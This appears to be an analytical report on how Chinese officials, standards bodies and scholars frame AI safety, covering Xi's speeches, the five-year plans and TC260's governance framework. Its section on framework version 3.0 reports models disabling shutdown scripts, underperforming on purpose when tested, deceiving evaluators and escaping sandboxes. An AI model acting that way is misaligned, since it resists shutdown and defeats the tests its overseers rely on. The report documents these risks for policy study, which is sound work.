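# Chinese government and academic views on AI safety, compared with American and Russian approaches

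## The question, the word "anquan" and who speaks for China

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including harm that no one intended. People who work on it worry most about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The United Kingdom and the United States founded government institutes in 2023 to test such models, and other countries followed. China is the main competitor of the United States in building them. Its authorities published a national AI development plan in 2017 and issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021 and on generative AI in 2023. They have since produced many standards, frameworks and speeches. In much of this writing they promise safety in some form, but readers outside China disagree about what the promise covers.

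One common answer in American policy debates is that China does not care about AI safety. When someone proposes a duty on AI developers or a pause, others object that Beijing would never slow down. This objection is common enough that the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution spent a two-and-a-half-hour episode, *Nathan Goes to China*, rebutting it. Alex Colville makes a more careful sceptical case in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). He was replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Colville points to Chinese standards for generative AI that list 31 main risks developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content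 and generative AI, before they can legally launch it. When Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, two named none and praised government policy instead. He accepts that some of the 31 risks match international concerns but concludes that political control comes first.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the opposite case. MIRI is an American group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The memo gathers statements by President Xi Jinping, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang and scientists such as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ding called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino" (an obvious danger that people ignore), and Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could one day cause human extinction.

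Colville and MIRI both have real evidence. Colville's comes from what companies must do before they release a product, while MIRI's comes from public statements by prominent people, which it lists without ranking a president's words above a professor's. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, takes a position between the two in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed while Chinese officials weigh control against speed, and that China has a community worried about frontier risk, but it has far less institutional power than the security and industrial ministries. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a news report by the broadcaster CNA, Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the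 risks and differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

### One word for safety and security

Part of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accident and malfunction, and security, meaning protection against an adversary. Chinese writers can use it without specifying which they mean, so English translators have to choose.

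Xi's July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every year in Shanghai, gives a clear example. One of the questions he asked was 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障? The official English text, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, translates this as "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" An unofficial translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, Xi (2026), in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, translates 安全 (anquan) as "safety" instead. The Chinese sentence allows either reading, but "security" will make an English reader think of hackers tampering with the algorithm, while "safety" will suggest an algorithm that refuses a loan or misreads a scan without anyone attacking it.

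Six days later the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, put much the same question to Xiao Qian, a scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua University. Her answer, in *确保人工智能始终服务于人，而不是替代人的最终判断* (2026) ("Ensure that AI always serves people and does not replace their final judgement"), covered both meanings of *anquan*. She said that if algorithms develop a systematic bias or come under attack, the effects could spread quickly through finance, medicine, transport and energy.

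Titles cause the same trouble. 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 is the title of a set of requirements for generative AI services. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index of Chinese policy documents, translates it as basic "security" requirements. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University chose "safety" when it translated a later draft. But CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* notes that the draft deals mainly with keeping models from producing content the Communist Party dislikes, from pornography to criticism of its hold on power, which neither English word suggests. Conversely, DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) has "security" in its English title, yet its passage on what *anquan* means for AI begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

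Some translators therefore write "safety/security" wherever the meaning is open. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, does so in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), and he also shows that the surrounding text can often settle the meaning. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders held about once every five years to set economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version. Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds much more like a call for a regulator. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and biosafety, and the drafters dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan infers that they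 meant large-scale danger to the public, not censorship. This is strong evidence against the view that *anquan* always means political control when officials apply it to AI.

The word *kekong* (可控), "controllable", which often accompanies *anquan*, is just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's phrase "human control" is similarly unclear, and Lee asks whose control he means.

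### Four kinds of risk

Because the words overlap, it helps to sort Chinese texts by the harm they describe. Chinese regulators see content risk as the risk that AI produces false, illegal or politically unacceptable material. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, put this at the top of six categories of AI risk in a September 2026 essay. According to Lee, Chen warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest.

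Data and cyber risk covers leaked personal data, poisoned training data and attacks on models or on the networks around them. Chen also had these risks in mind when he wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, as Reuters reported in *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, published by NDTV.

Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a weapon. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a September 2025 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, says that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls this perhaps the most detailed official Chinese acknowledgement that training a modern model involves knowledge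 with dangerous uses.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop or reverse, and it does not require an attacker or criminal. The 2024 version of the same framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, NDTV reported. Some in Beijing may find this less frightening than people in California do. Lily Kuo suggests in the *Straits Times* that this is because the authorities could shut the system down, cut off the internet and detain whoever was responsible (Kuo, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*). Those measures might not work against a system that had already copied itself abroad.

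Some risks fit more than one category. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported that in September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance over frontier models that break out of a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack outside systems. That would be both a loss of control and a cyberattack. A risk can also be classified as a national security issue and still be recognized as a distinct risk. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported on an international relations scholar at Tongji University who wants the state to classify existential risk from AI this way, which would raise its standing. The description of a harm is therefore more informative than the heading officials place it under.

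### Who speaks with what authority

*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024), a talk by Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, from binding regulation to softer measures. This order differs from the political rank of the speaker. A speech by Xi politically outranks every regulation but places no legal duty on any company, while a CAC rule little read outside the industry can keep a product off the market.

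The Party leadership is at the top and consists of Xi as General Secretary, the Politburo of two dozen senior officials, and the Central Committee. Its texts are short and general, and lower bodies take their direction from them. The Politburo's study sessions, where members hear a briefing and then Xi speaks, are among the better signals of what has the leadership's attention. The April 2025 session was the first on AI in seven years, according to AI Safety in China. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns the leadership's direction into national plans, such as the 2017 development plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy.

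Below it, the ministries and regulators that write the rules have different priorities. According to Lee, the CAC and the Ministry of State Security favour control. The National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology push for fast adoption. The Ministry of Science and Technology has jointly issued rules for ethics review. The division is not strict, since the industry ministry also co-signed the rules on labelling AI-generated content. A minister's signed essay, like Chen's, shows what his ministry wants but is not binding outside it.

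TC260 works under the CAC and issues technical standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary, although the CAC guided its development and experts from state institutes, universities and companies took part. Such a document can quickly lead to binding rules. According to Sheehan and Singer, within four months of the first version TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of these, on labelling, were in force within the year.

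Next are state-affiliated institutes, which can be close to those in power without having any authority themselves. They include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which advises on AI and evaluates it, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions whose Chinese name, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), puts "development" before "safety".

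Analysts disagree about how much university scholars influence policy. Sheehan argues that they have more influence than their American peers, because they fill the government's advisory bodies while technology executives keep quiet. Gao Wen of Peking University, who co-wrote a 2021 paper on catastrophic risk from artificial general intelligence, was as of 2024 the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. However, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds that many academic debates have had little effect on policymaking. Both accounts can be true if scholars can put an idea into official language more easily than into law. Two 2024 texts titled "Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China" are scholars' proposals with no legal force, although zh-ai-community lists them among State Council and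 ministry documents.

Companies say the least in public. Lee observes that a Chinese developer has more to fear from breaching the content rules than from crossing any future capability threshold.

One phrase shows why the ranking is useful. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that people should ensure AI "is always under human control". This was soft law from a single ministry, and Sheehan cautions against reading the leadership's views into it. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023, and he said them himself in Shanghai in July 2026. Over those five years the wording hardly changed and still created no duty for developers, but its source rose from a committee to the head of the Party.

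### Five questions and the evidence for them

Whether a state treats AI safety as its own concern depends on the answers to five questions, which apply equally to China, the United States and Russia.

1. Is AI safety named separately? A text that mentions AI only as one more item under cybersecurity or propaganda does not count.
2. Does it cover risks from the system itself, beyond content, data and cyber risk? A document can have "AI safety" in its title and deal almost wholly with forbidden content.
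3. Does an institution have it as its job, with staff and money? AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that CnAISDA had neither dedicated staff nor a budget of its own.
4. Is there a binding duty, so that a developer who ignores the risk breaks a rule?
5. Are tests run and acted on? An evaluation counts for more if a bad result can delay or change a release.

Speeches and plans can answer the question about naming. They show what leaders want others to hear and do, but very little about what they privately believe. Asked how China's leaders understand AI, Sheehan told China Media Project that "we don't really know". Frameworks show which dangers the experts around a regulator recognise, though a list of nearly thirty risks doesn't show which would take priority if two of them conflicted. Laws and mandatory standards show what companies owe the state, but enforcement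 needs separate proof. Expert writing can show where policy may go next, but it can just as easily have no effect. Surveys and press debate need particular care in China, where public quiet about AI reflects control rather than consent, as Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*. Published tests prove that someone can measure a danger. Company pledges are not proof of compliance; by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments that developers made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Military doctrine shows how armed forces mean to fight, which may conflict with what the same government's diplomats vote for. Diplomatic texts are the hardest to interpret, because a state may sign them for reasons that have little to do with the risk. Sheehan notes that the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, which China joined in 2023,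 placed no new requirements on it, and that Chinese officials had long worried about losing their seat at the table.

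## What China's leaders and national plans say

China's leaders have said since 2017 that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控). The State Council told officials to keep AI development so in its New Generation AI Development Plan, issued that July, which also set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Xi Jinping repeated the three words at the Politburo's study sessions on AI in 2018 and April 2025, and again in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) on 17 July 2026. The official translation of that speech uses "secure" instead of "reliable".

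The harms that leaders and planners mention alongside these words have changed considerably. The table sorts the main texts by the four kinds of risk. "None specific" means the speaker or drafters mentioned AI risk only in general terms.

| Text | Risks named | What stands beside the safety clause | Orders to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | Data | Growth, social stability, national security | Yes, to ministries and provinces |
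| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Content, data, misuse; also asks for "human control" | Equal rights to develop AI | No, an appeal to other countries |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | None specific | Cybersecurity and public safety, in a chapter on national security | Yes, to Party and state, by 2029 |
| Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 | None specific | Competition between countries, UN rules | No |
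| Politburo session on AI, April 2025 | None specific | Self-reliance, applications | Yes, in general terms |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Data, misuse | Infrastructure, open source, the Global South | No |
| Xi to the Politburo on future industries, January 2026 | Data, loss of control | Industrial growth | Yes, in general terms |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Content, data | Productivity, employment | Yes, to ministries and provinces |
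| Xi at WAIC, July 2026 | Misuse, loss of control | Growth, objections to other countries' security policies | No |

### From jobs to human control

The planners who drafted China's 2017 AI plan worried mostly about AI's effects on society. They wrote that it could change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and upset the norms of international relations. They wanted officials to monitor its effects on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. They also expected AI to help maintain public order and social stability by detecting shifts in the mood of groups early. The plan carried more administrative weight than most later texts. The State Council sent it to every ministry and province to carry out, and it set 2025 as the date by which China should be able to assess and control AI's safety risks.

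Chinese diplomats talked about losing control of AI well before Xi did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that countries must prevent AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". In a passage quoted in MIRI's memo, he added that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

Three months later Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative. It includes the phrase about human control, warns that terrorists and organised criminals might misuse AI, and objects to using AI for disinformation and interference in other countries' affairs. It also demands equal rights for all countries to develop AI and criticises exclusive groups that obstruct others, a clear enough reference to American export controls on advanced chips. The Initiative is addressed to other governments and places no duties on them or on Chinese developers.

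The Third Plenum decision of July 2024 contains only one clause on AI safety, but the Party gave itself until 2029 to complete all the reforms in the document. Sheehan's argument that the clause concerns large-scale danger to the public still seems right, although the drafters put it in the same sentence as a call to strengthen cybersecurity institutions. They did not specify which ministry would build the new oversight system or which risks it would cover.

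Vice Premier Ding's "gray rhino" warning at Davos in January 2025 concerned competition between countries, not failures of the technology, though it often appears in lists of Chinese safety statements. He proposed rules, negotiated under the United Nations, that would make AI "Ali Baba's treasure cave" instead of a "Pandora's Box". A Chinese official has reasons to dislike an unrestrained race with the United States even if he thinks the systems are harmless.

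### Five-year plans and study sessions

At the Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping discussed industry before risk. The official headline, as translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), begins with self-reliance, and Xi dwelt on improving domestic chips and software and using AI in scientific research. He then said that AI "brings unprecedented risks and challenges", according to the state news agency's report in China Daily, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He called for new laws and a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but did not say what the system should look for.

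ChinaTalk explains that the public sees only a summary of these two-hour meetings, so outsiders do not know what else the members heard that day. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, the scientist who briefed them, warned at WAIC three months later that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). He had not previously spoken in public about such risks. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, but there is no evidence either way.

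The July 2025 conference also produced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which has 13 proposals. Its safety proposals are more technical than anything in the leaders' speeches. They include shared platforms for safety tests whose results other countries would accept, exchanges of information about threats, more spending on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its output), safety guidelines for open-source communities, and ways to trace misuse. The plan also covers clean power, data centres and computing for the Global South, according to the translation in Digital Watch's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. MIRI credits the plan to the foreign ministry, but Concordia AI notes that it came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and that no government body has publicly taken responsibility for carrying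 it out.

The 15th Five-Year Plan has much more force. It sets domestic policy for 2026 to 2030 and influences budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives. It also covers AI safety in more detail than the previous plan, which had a brief phrase about AI safety technology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The newsletter's heading, that AI safety has entered a five-year plan for the first time, is therefore a little too strong. The planners want stronger registration of algorithms, more security assessments, better laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management over the "full AI lifecycle". They repeat Xi's request for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

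The planners' only concrete examples of risk, however, are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". They give far more sustained attention to employment, with provisions on monitoring the labour market, retraining and keeping people in work. They also call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work, although Concordia AI warns that the Chinese term can simply mean general-purpose AI. In either case, the planners encourage research towards more general systems without mentioning loss of control, the danger that scientists such as Zheng associate with such systems.

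Other documents from the same meeting of the legislature were a little more specific about institutions. The National Development and Reform Commission promised to speed up work on "an AI safety risk prevention and control framework". A year earlier it had mentioned only integrating safety and ethics into research and applications. The legislature's standing committee promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as the year before.

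### When Xi began to mention loss of control

Xi had already gone further than the Five-Year Plan when he addressed a closed Politburo meeting on 30 January 2026 about "future industries", technologies that the leadership expects to drive later growth. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, briefed the meeting. Six months earlier, Yu had warned at WAIC that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In the state news agency's summary, published the next day and translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi told officials only to "guard against related risks".

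The speech itself appeared on 1 June in Qiushi, the Party's leading theory journal, and an English version is available as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). The Chinese text contains a longer warning, in which Xi asked officials to prepare for new kinds of risk such as 技术失控 (technology getting out of control), ethical failures and the abuse of data. Loss of control comes first in the list, but he was talking about new technologies in general, so the phrase could also cover an accident in a biology laboratory.

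In a speech to the country's scientists on 8 July, Xi singled out AI as a frontier technology whose "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a move from saying that AI "might go wrong" to saying that it "is going wrong". The text hardly supports that reading, since the phrase also implies benefits, and ethics and security came last of the speech's six points (full text in Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*). But Xi asked for better assessment of security risks from science and technology, and asked again for early warning and emergency response.

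Nine days later at WAIC, Xi said that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She also notes that he distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks". Inherent risks would arise in the system itself, and secondary ones from its effects on the world. Arcesati thinks this may mean Xi worries about flaws in how developers design models. But she doubts that Chinese leaders share many foreign researchers' concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

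Safety was the second of four points in Xi's WAIC speech. He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "is always under human control". In the next sentence he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others, again targeting American restrictions. MIRI's memo, a work of advocacy, quotes the first sentence but not the second. The omission does not change what Xi said about human control, but readers of the memo would not learn that he also used the safety part of his speech to argue against American policy.

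Xi also promised resources in the speech, including 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. But he gave no number, date or responsible body for the measures against loss of control.

### Development and security

Xi usually mentions safety together with development. In January and on 8 July he told Chinese audiences to 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinate development and security", though translators often write "balance"). At WAIC he instead used 发展和安全并重, which gives the two equal weight and also appears in the 2023 Initiative. The pairing is older than his speeches about AI safety and applies to many other policies. In a 2016 speech about the internet, he called security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security.

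In the Chinese formula, AI safety and speed are supposed to support each other, whereas people who argue about AI in the United States often assume that more safety means less speed. On this view, slow development is a security problem because a country that falls behind depends on foreign chips and software that a rival can cut off. Chinese commentators have a saying, 不发展是最大的不安全 ("failing to develop is the greatest insecurity"). Xi did not use it at WAIC, where he compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He did not say which should take priority when it cannot do both.

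The saying shifts the burden of proof to officials who want to hold back a model for further tests. They would have to show that the delay leaves China more secure overall, and colleagues could answer that the delay is the bigger danger. A regulator can also use the saying to argue for caution, on the grounds that a serious accident would set the industry back by years. Since both sides can use the saying, the outcome probably depends on which ministry is stronger and on how close American competitors seem to be.

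### Words for foreign audiences?

A sceptic could accept that these quotations are accurate and still dismiss them as easy to make and binding on nobody. Expressing concern about safety also helps China pursue its aims of influencing international AI rules and getting developing countries to adopt its models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders have more reason to show such concern as their country's models approach the frontier, but she leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Johanna Costigan, also writing there, thinks Washington was not the target audience for Xi's promises to respect the diversity of cultures. She expects those promises to have more influence in countries without frontier AI companies, which make up most of the world.

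If the sceptic is right, texts meant for foreigners should contain stronger warnings than texts meant for Chinese officials. This was the case in 2023. Zhang spoke in New York about the stop button, and the Initiative, which asked for human control, was a diplomatic document. Among the domestic texts, the summary of the April 2025 Politburo session and the Five-Year Plan contain only general language about risk or examples from data protection and deepfakes.

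The Chinese and official English versions of Xi's WAIC speech differ slightly. In Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and security, while the English reads "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". Foreign readers therefore see a stronger commitment to safety than Chinese readers do.

The leadership also gives more attention to controlling domestic information than to the risk of losing control of AI. In November 2025 the Politburo devoted a whole study session to managing online content. According to the commentary in CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), Xi appeared to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. Two months later, a speech about industry mentioned loss of control in a single phrase.

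That phrase is nevertheless hard to explain as propaganda aimed at foreigners. Xi was addressing the Politburo behind closed doors, and the state news agency left the words out of the summary that foreign analysts would read first. Qiushi's editors could have added them before printing the speech in June, weeks before WAIC, but a Chinese-language journal for Party officials would be an odd place to start a campaign to influence foreigners. The January text also includes the same system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response that Xi called for at the Politburo in April 2025 and before an international audience in July 2026.

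Xi's foreign and domestic audiences also overlap. Twelve days after the WAIC speech, the Party committee of Jishou University, in Hunan province, put it first on its agenda and handed out the Chinese text in a file marked as internal material. Party bodies across China study Xi's speeches in this way, so the people who run Chinese institutions soon read what he tells foreign guests, and his speechwriters know it. The cheap-talk objection therefore explains what Xi said in 2026 rather badly, though it accounts well for what Chinese diplomats said in 2023.

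### How the wording reaches ministries

Chinese officials treat a leader's wording as an instruction and build their own plans and reports around it. A ministry can cite a phrase Xi has used when it asks for staff, money or new rules. Some of Xi's AI phrases reappear in later documents. His April 2025 call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response appeared in the Five-Year Plan eleven months later, and Concordia AI noted how closely the plan followed his wording.

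On 10 December 2025, Xi told the annual conference that sets economic policy to 完善人工智能治理 (improve AI governance), directly after calling for the AI Plus programme to be extended. Premier Li Qiang promised the legislature the same in the March 2026 government work report, which Concordia AI says was the first to contain such language.

The industry ministry responded even faster. On 1 June 2026, the day Qiushi printed Xi's speech on future industries, People's Daily carried an article by the industry minister, Li Lecheng, on how to put the speech into practice (Li, 2026, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries*). He must have had the text in advance. At the March meeting of the legislature, Li had told reporters that he wanted to "especially emphasize" safety and that AI must remain under people's control. His ministry favours fast adoption, so it had little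 to gain from his raising the subject.

China's leaders have talked about loss of control more than they have acted on it. Xi raised it with the Politburo in January, but the Five-Year Plan in March covered only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy. Drafting had begun long before his speech, which may fully explain the omission. Even so, the ministries received only a general request for warning and response systems, which they can meet with existing tools such as algorithm registration and content checks. Instructions about development are much easier to measure. At the same meeting, the head of the National Development and Reform Commission projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030, which gives officials a specific figure and deadline.

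Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects the WAIC speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies may publish. A comprehensive AI law looks further off. Concordia AI expects the legislature to keep adding AI provisions to existing statutes, as it did in 2025 when it wrote AI safety into the Cybersecurity Law.

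## What Chinese risk frameworks, standards and laws require

Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework includes the request for measures against loss of control that Xi Jinping made in Shanghai two months earlier. TC260 released the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on 新华网, the state news agency's website. The framework is an unusually full official account of what can go wrong with AI, but it is not legally binding. The binding rules for companies cover fewer kinds of harm, and most of them concern what chatbots tell the public.

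### Three versions of the framework

TC260 has revised the framework every September since 2024. In each version, it classifies the risks, matches them with technical countermeasures, and then recommends management measures for government and companies.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of risks | Those inherent in the technology and those arising from its use | Adds derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society | The same three, with new headings for agents and robots |
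| Loss of control | A future danger, listed under ethics | A derivative risk; preventing it becomes a principle | Also a defect seen in current models |
| Open-source models | Favours sharing; warns that reused models pass on flaws | Warns that open release can spread flaws and help criminals | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy |
| Weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and missiles | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge | Cyberweapons that operate on their own |
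| Agents | No heading of their own | No heading of their own | A risk heading and an appendix |
| Countermeasures | Keep weapons data out of training | Grade risks; build a safety assessment system | Regulatory sandboxes; identities and limited permissions for agents |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already included loss of control, but placed it at the end of its list, among ethical problems. It gave more practical guidance on weapons, asking developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data.

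Version 2.0 of the framework refined the classification of risks and introduced principles for grading them by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The Carnegie Endowment found the framework's call for an "AI safety assessment system" especially notable, but cautioned that the science of measuring AI risks is immature in China and everywhere else.

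Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained the latest revision on state television. In the interview, which appears in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), he said that large models had moved since late 2025 from answering questions to carrying out tasks. What an agent does online can now have effects in the physical world, and he gave this as the reason for the separate headings on agents and robots. (An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task of many steps, using other software as it goes.)

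### What version 3.0 adds

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. It says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this improvement will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

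The section on defects in models is more specific. It says that to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports, without naming any company. Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and continued the task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. Still others broke out of an isolated environment and entered real outside systems to raise their test scores. The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

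TC260 lists all this under "inherent" risks, alongside hallucination (the generation of false information). It therefore treats deception and resistance to shutdown as faults of the technology, which can appear without a criminal or a foreign enemy. This is strong evidence on the second of the five questions, whether a state recognises risks that come from the system itself. It also partly answers Rebecca Arcesati's doubt that Chinese leaders share foreign researchers' concern about alignment. TC260 states explicitly that insufficient alignment during training leaves a model without reliable safety rules, although a standards committee may recognise this problem before the country's leaders do.

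The passage on open-source models is surprisingly balanced, given that Chinese companies promote them. TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety mechanisms. It also says that users of open models can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that the developer cannot update every copy in circulation. Version 3.0 lists prohibited acts in downloading and using open models, according to the television interview, but it is voluntary and so can only discourage them.

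Agent risks fall into four groups: stolen identities or excessive permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and corrupted memory. An appendix describes how to manage an agent over its whole life. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the procedure to personnel management. The operator gives each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, the operator cancels its credentials and stops any processes still running. A national guidance document, GB/Z 185-2026, already covers agent identity.

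Under the heading of network security, TC260 also describes a form of loss of control. An agent with a legitimate task could decide on its own to attack a computer system and then carry out the attack, in serious cases causing a large incident without warning.

The document also contains a good deal of politics. One clause lists foreign export controls as an inherent safety risk because they can cut off chips, software and services. OhmyNews also found references to illegal information that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity, along with a principle that countries should not have to take sides. Near the front of its list, TC260 gives an example of technology escaping human control, a model that disables its own shutdown script. OhmyNews therefore draws too neat a contrast when it concludes that Americans fear this kind of escape, while China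 fears technology escaping the order of state and society.

Much of the language comes from Xi. The drafters say they are answering four "questions of the times" about AI, an apparent reference to his July speech. Their principle on loss of control repeats his list of measures and ends with his phrase about human control. They also call promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and the goal. Like Xi, TC260 doesn't tell officials how to choose between the two.

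### How much the framework counts for

The framework is a voluntary text from a standards committee, but some brief descriptions overstate its standing and make it sound like a law. AGORA, a database of AI policy, records the first version as "enacted" in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government" issued version 3.0.

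Wen calls the document a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against, and said this gives companies good reason to follow it before they are checked. According to Geopolitechs, the regulator keeps its influence over AI through TC260's yearly updates. A day after the framework's release, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned it when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings, the Press Trust of India reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

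Officials acknowledge that testing lags behind the written framework. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. He was quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the national radio broadcaster's website. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Chatbot developers already go through a similar process before launch, but the tests cover other dangers.

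### The 2023 measures

The central binding rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023. It took effect that August. Providers must uphold core socialist values and must not generate content that incites subversion, harms national unity or promotes terrorism. They must also use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information and take steps against discrimination. Providers that find illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

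The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that builds a model and uses it only internally. That makes sense for controlling content, since a model the public can't use won't spread forbidden opinions to them, but it leaves a large gap for loss of control. The models in TC260's box that broke out of isolation did so in tests, and a developer may run such tests months before it has a product to register.

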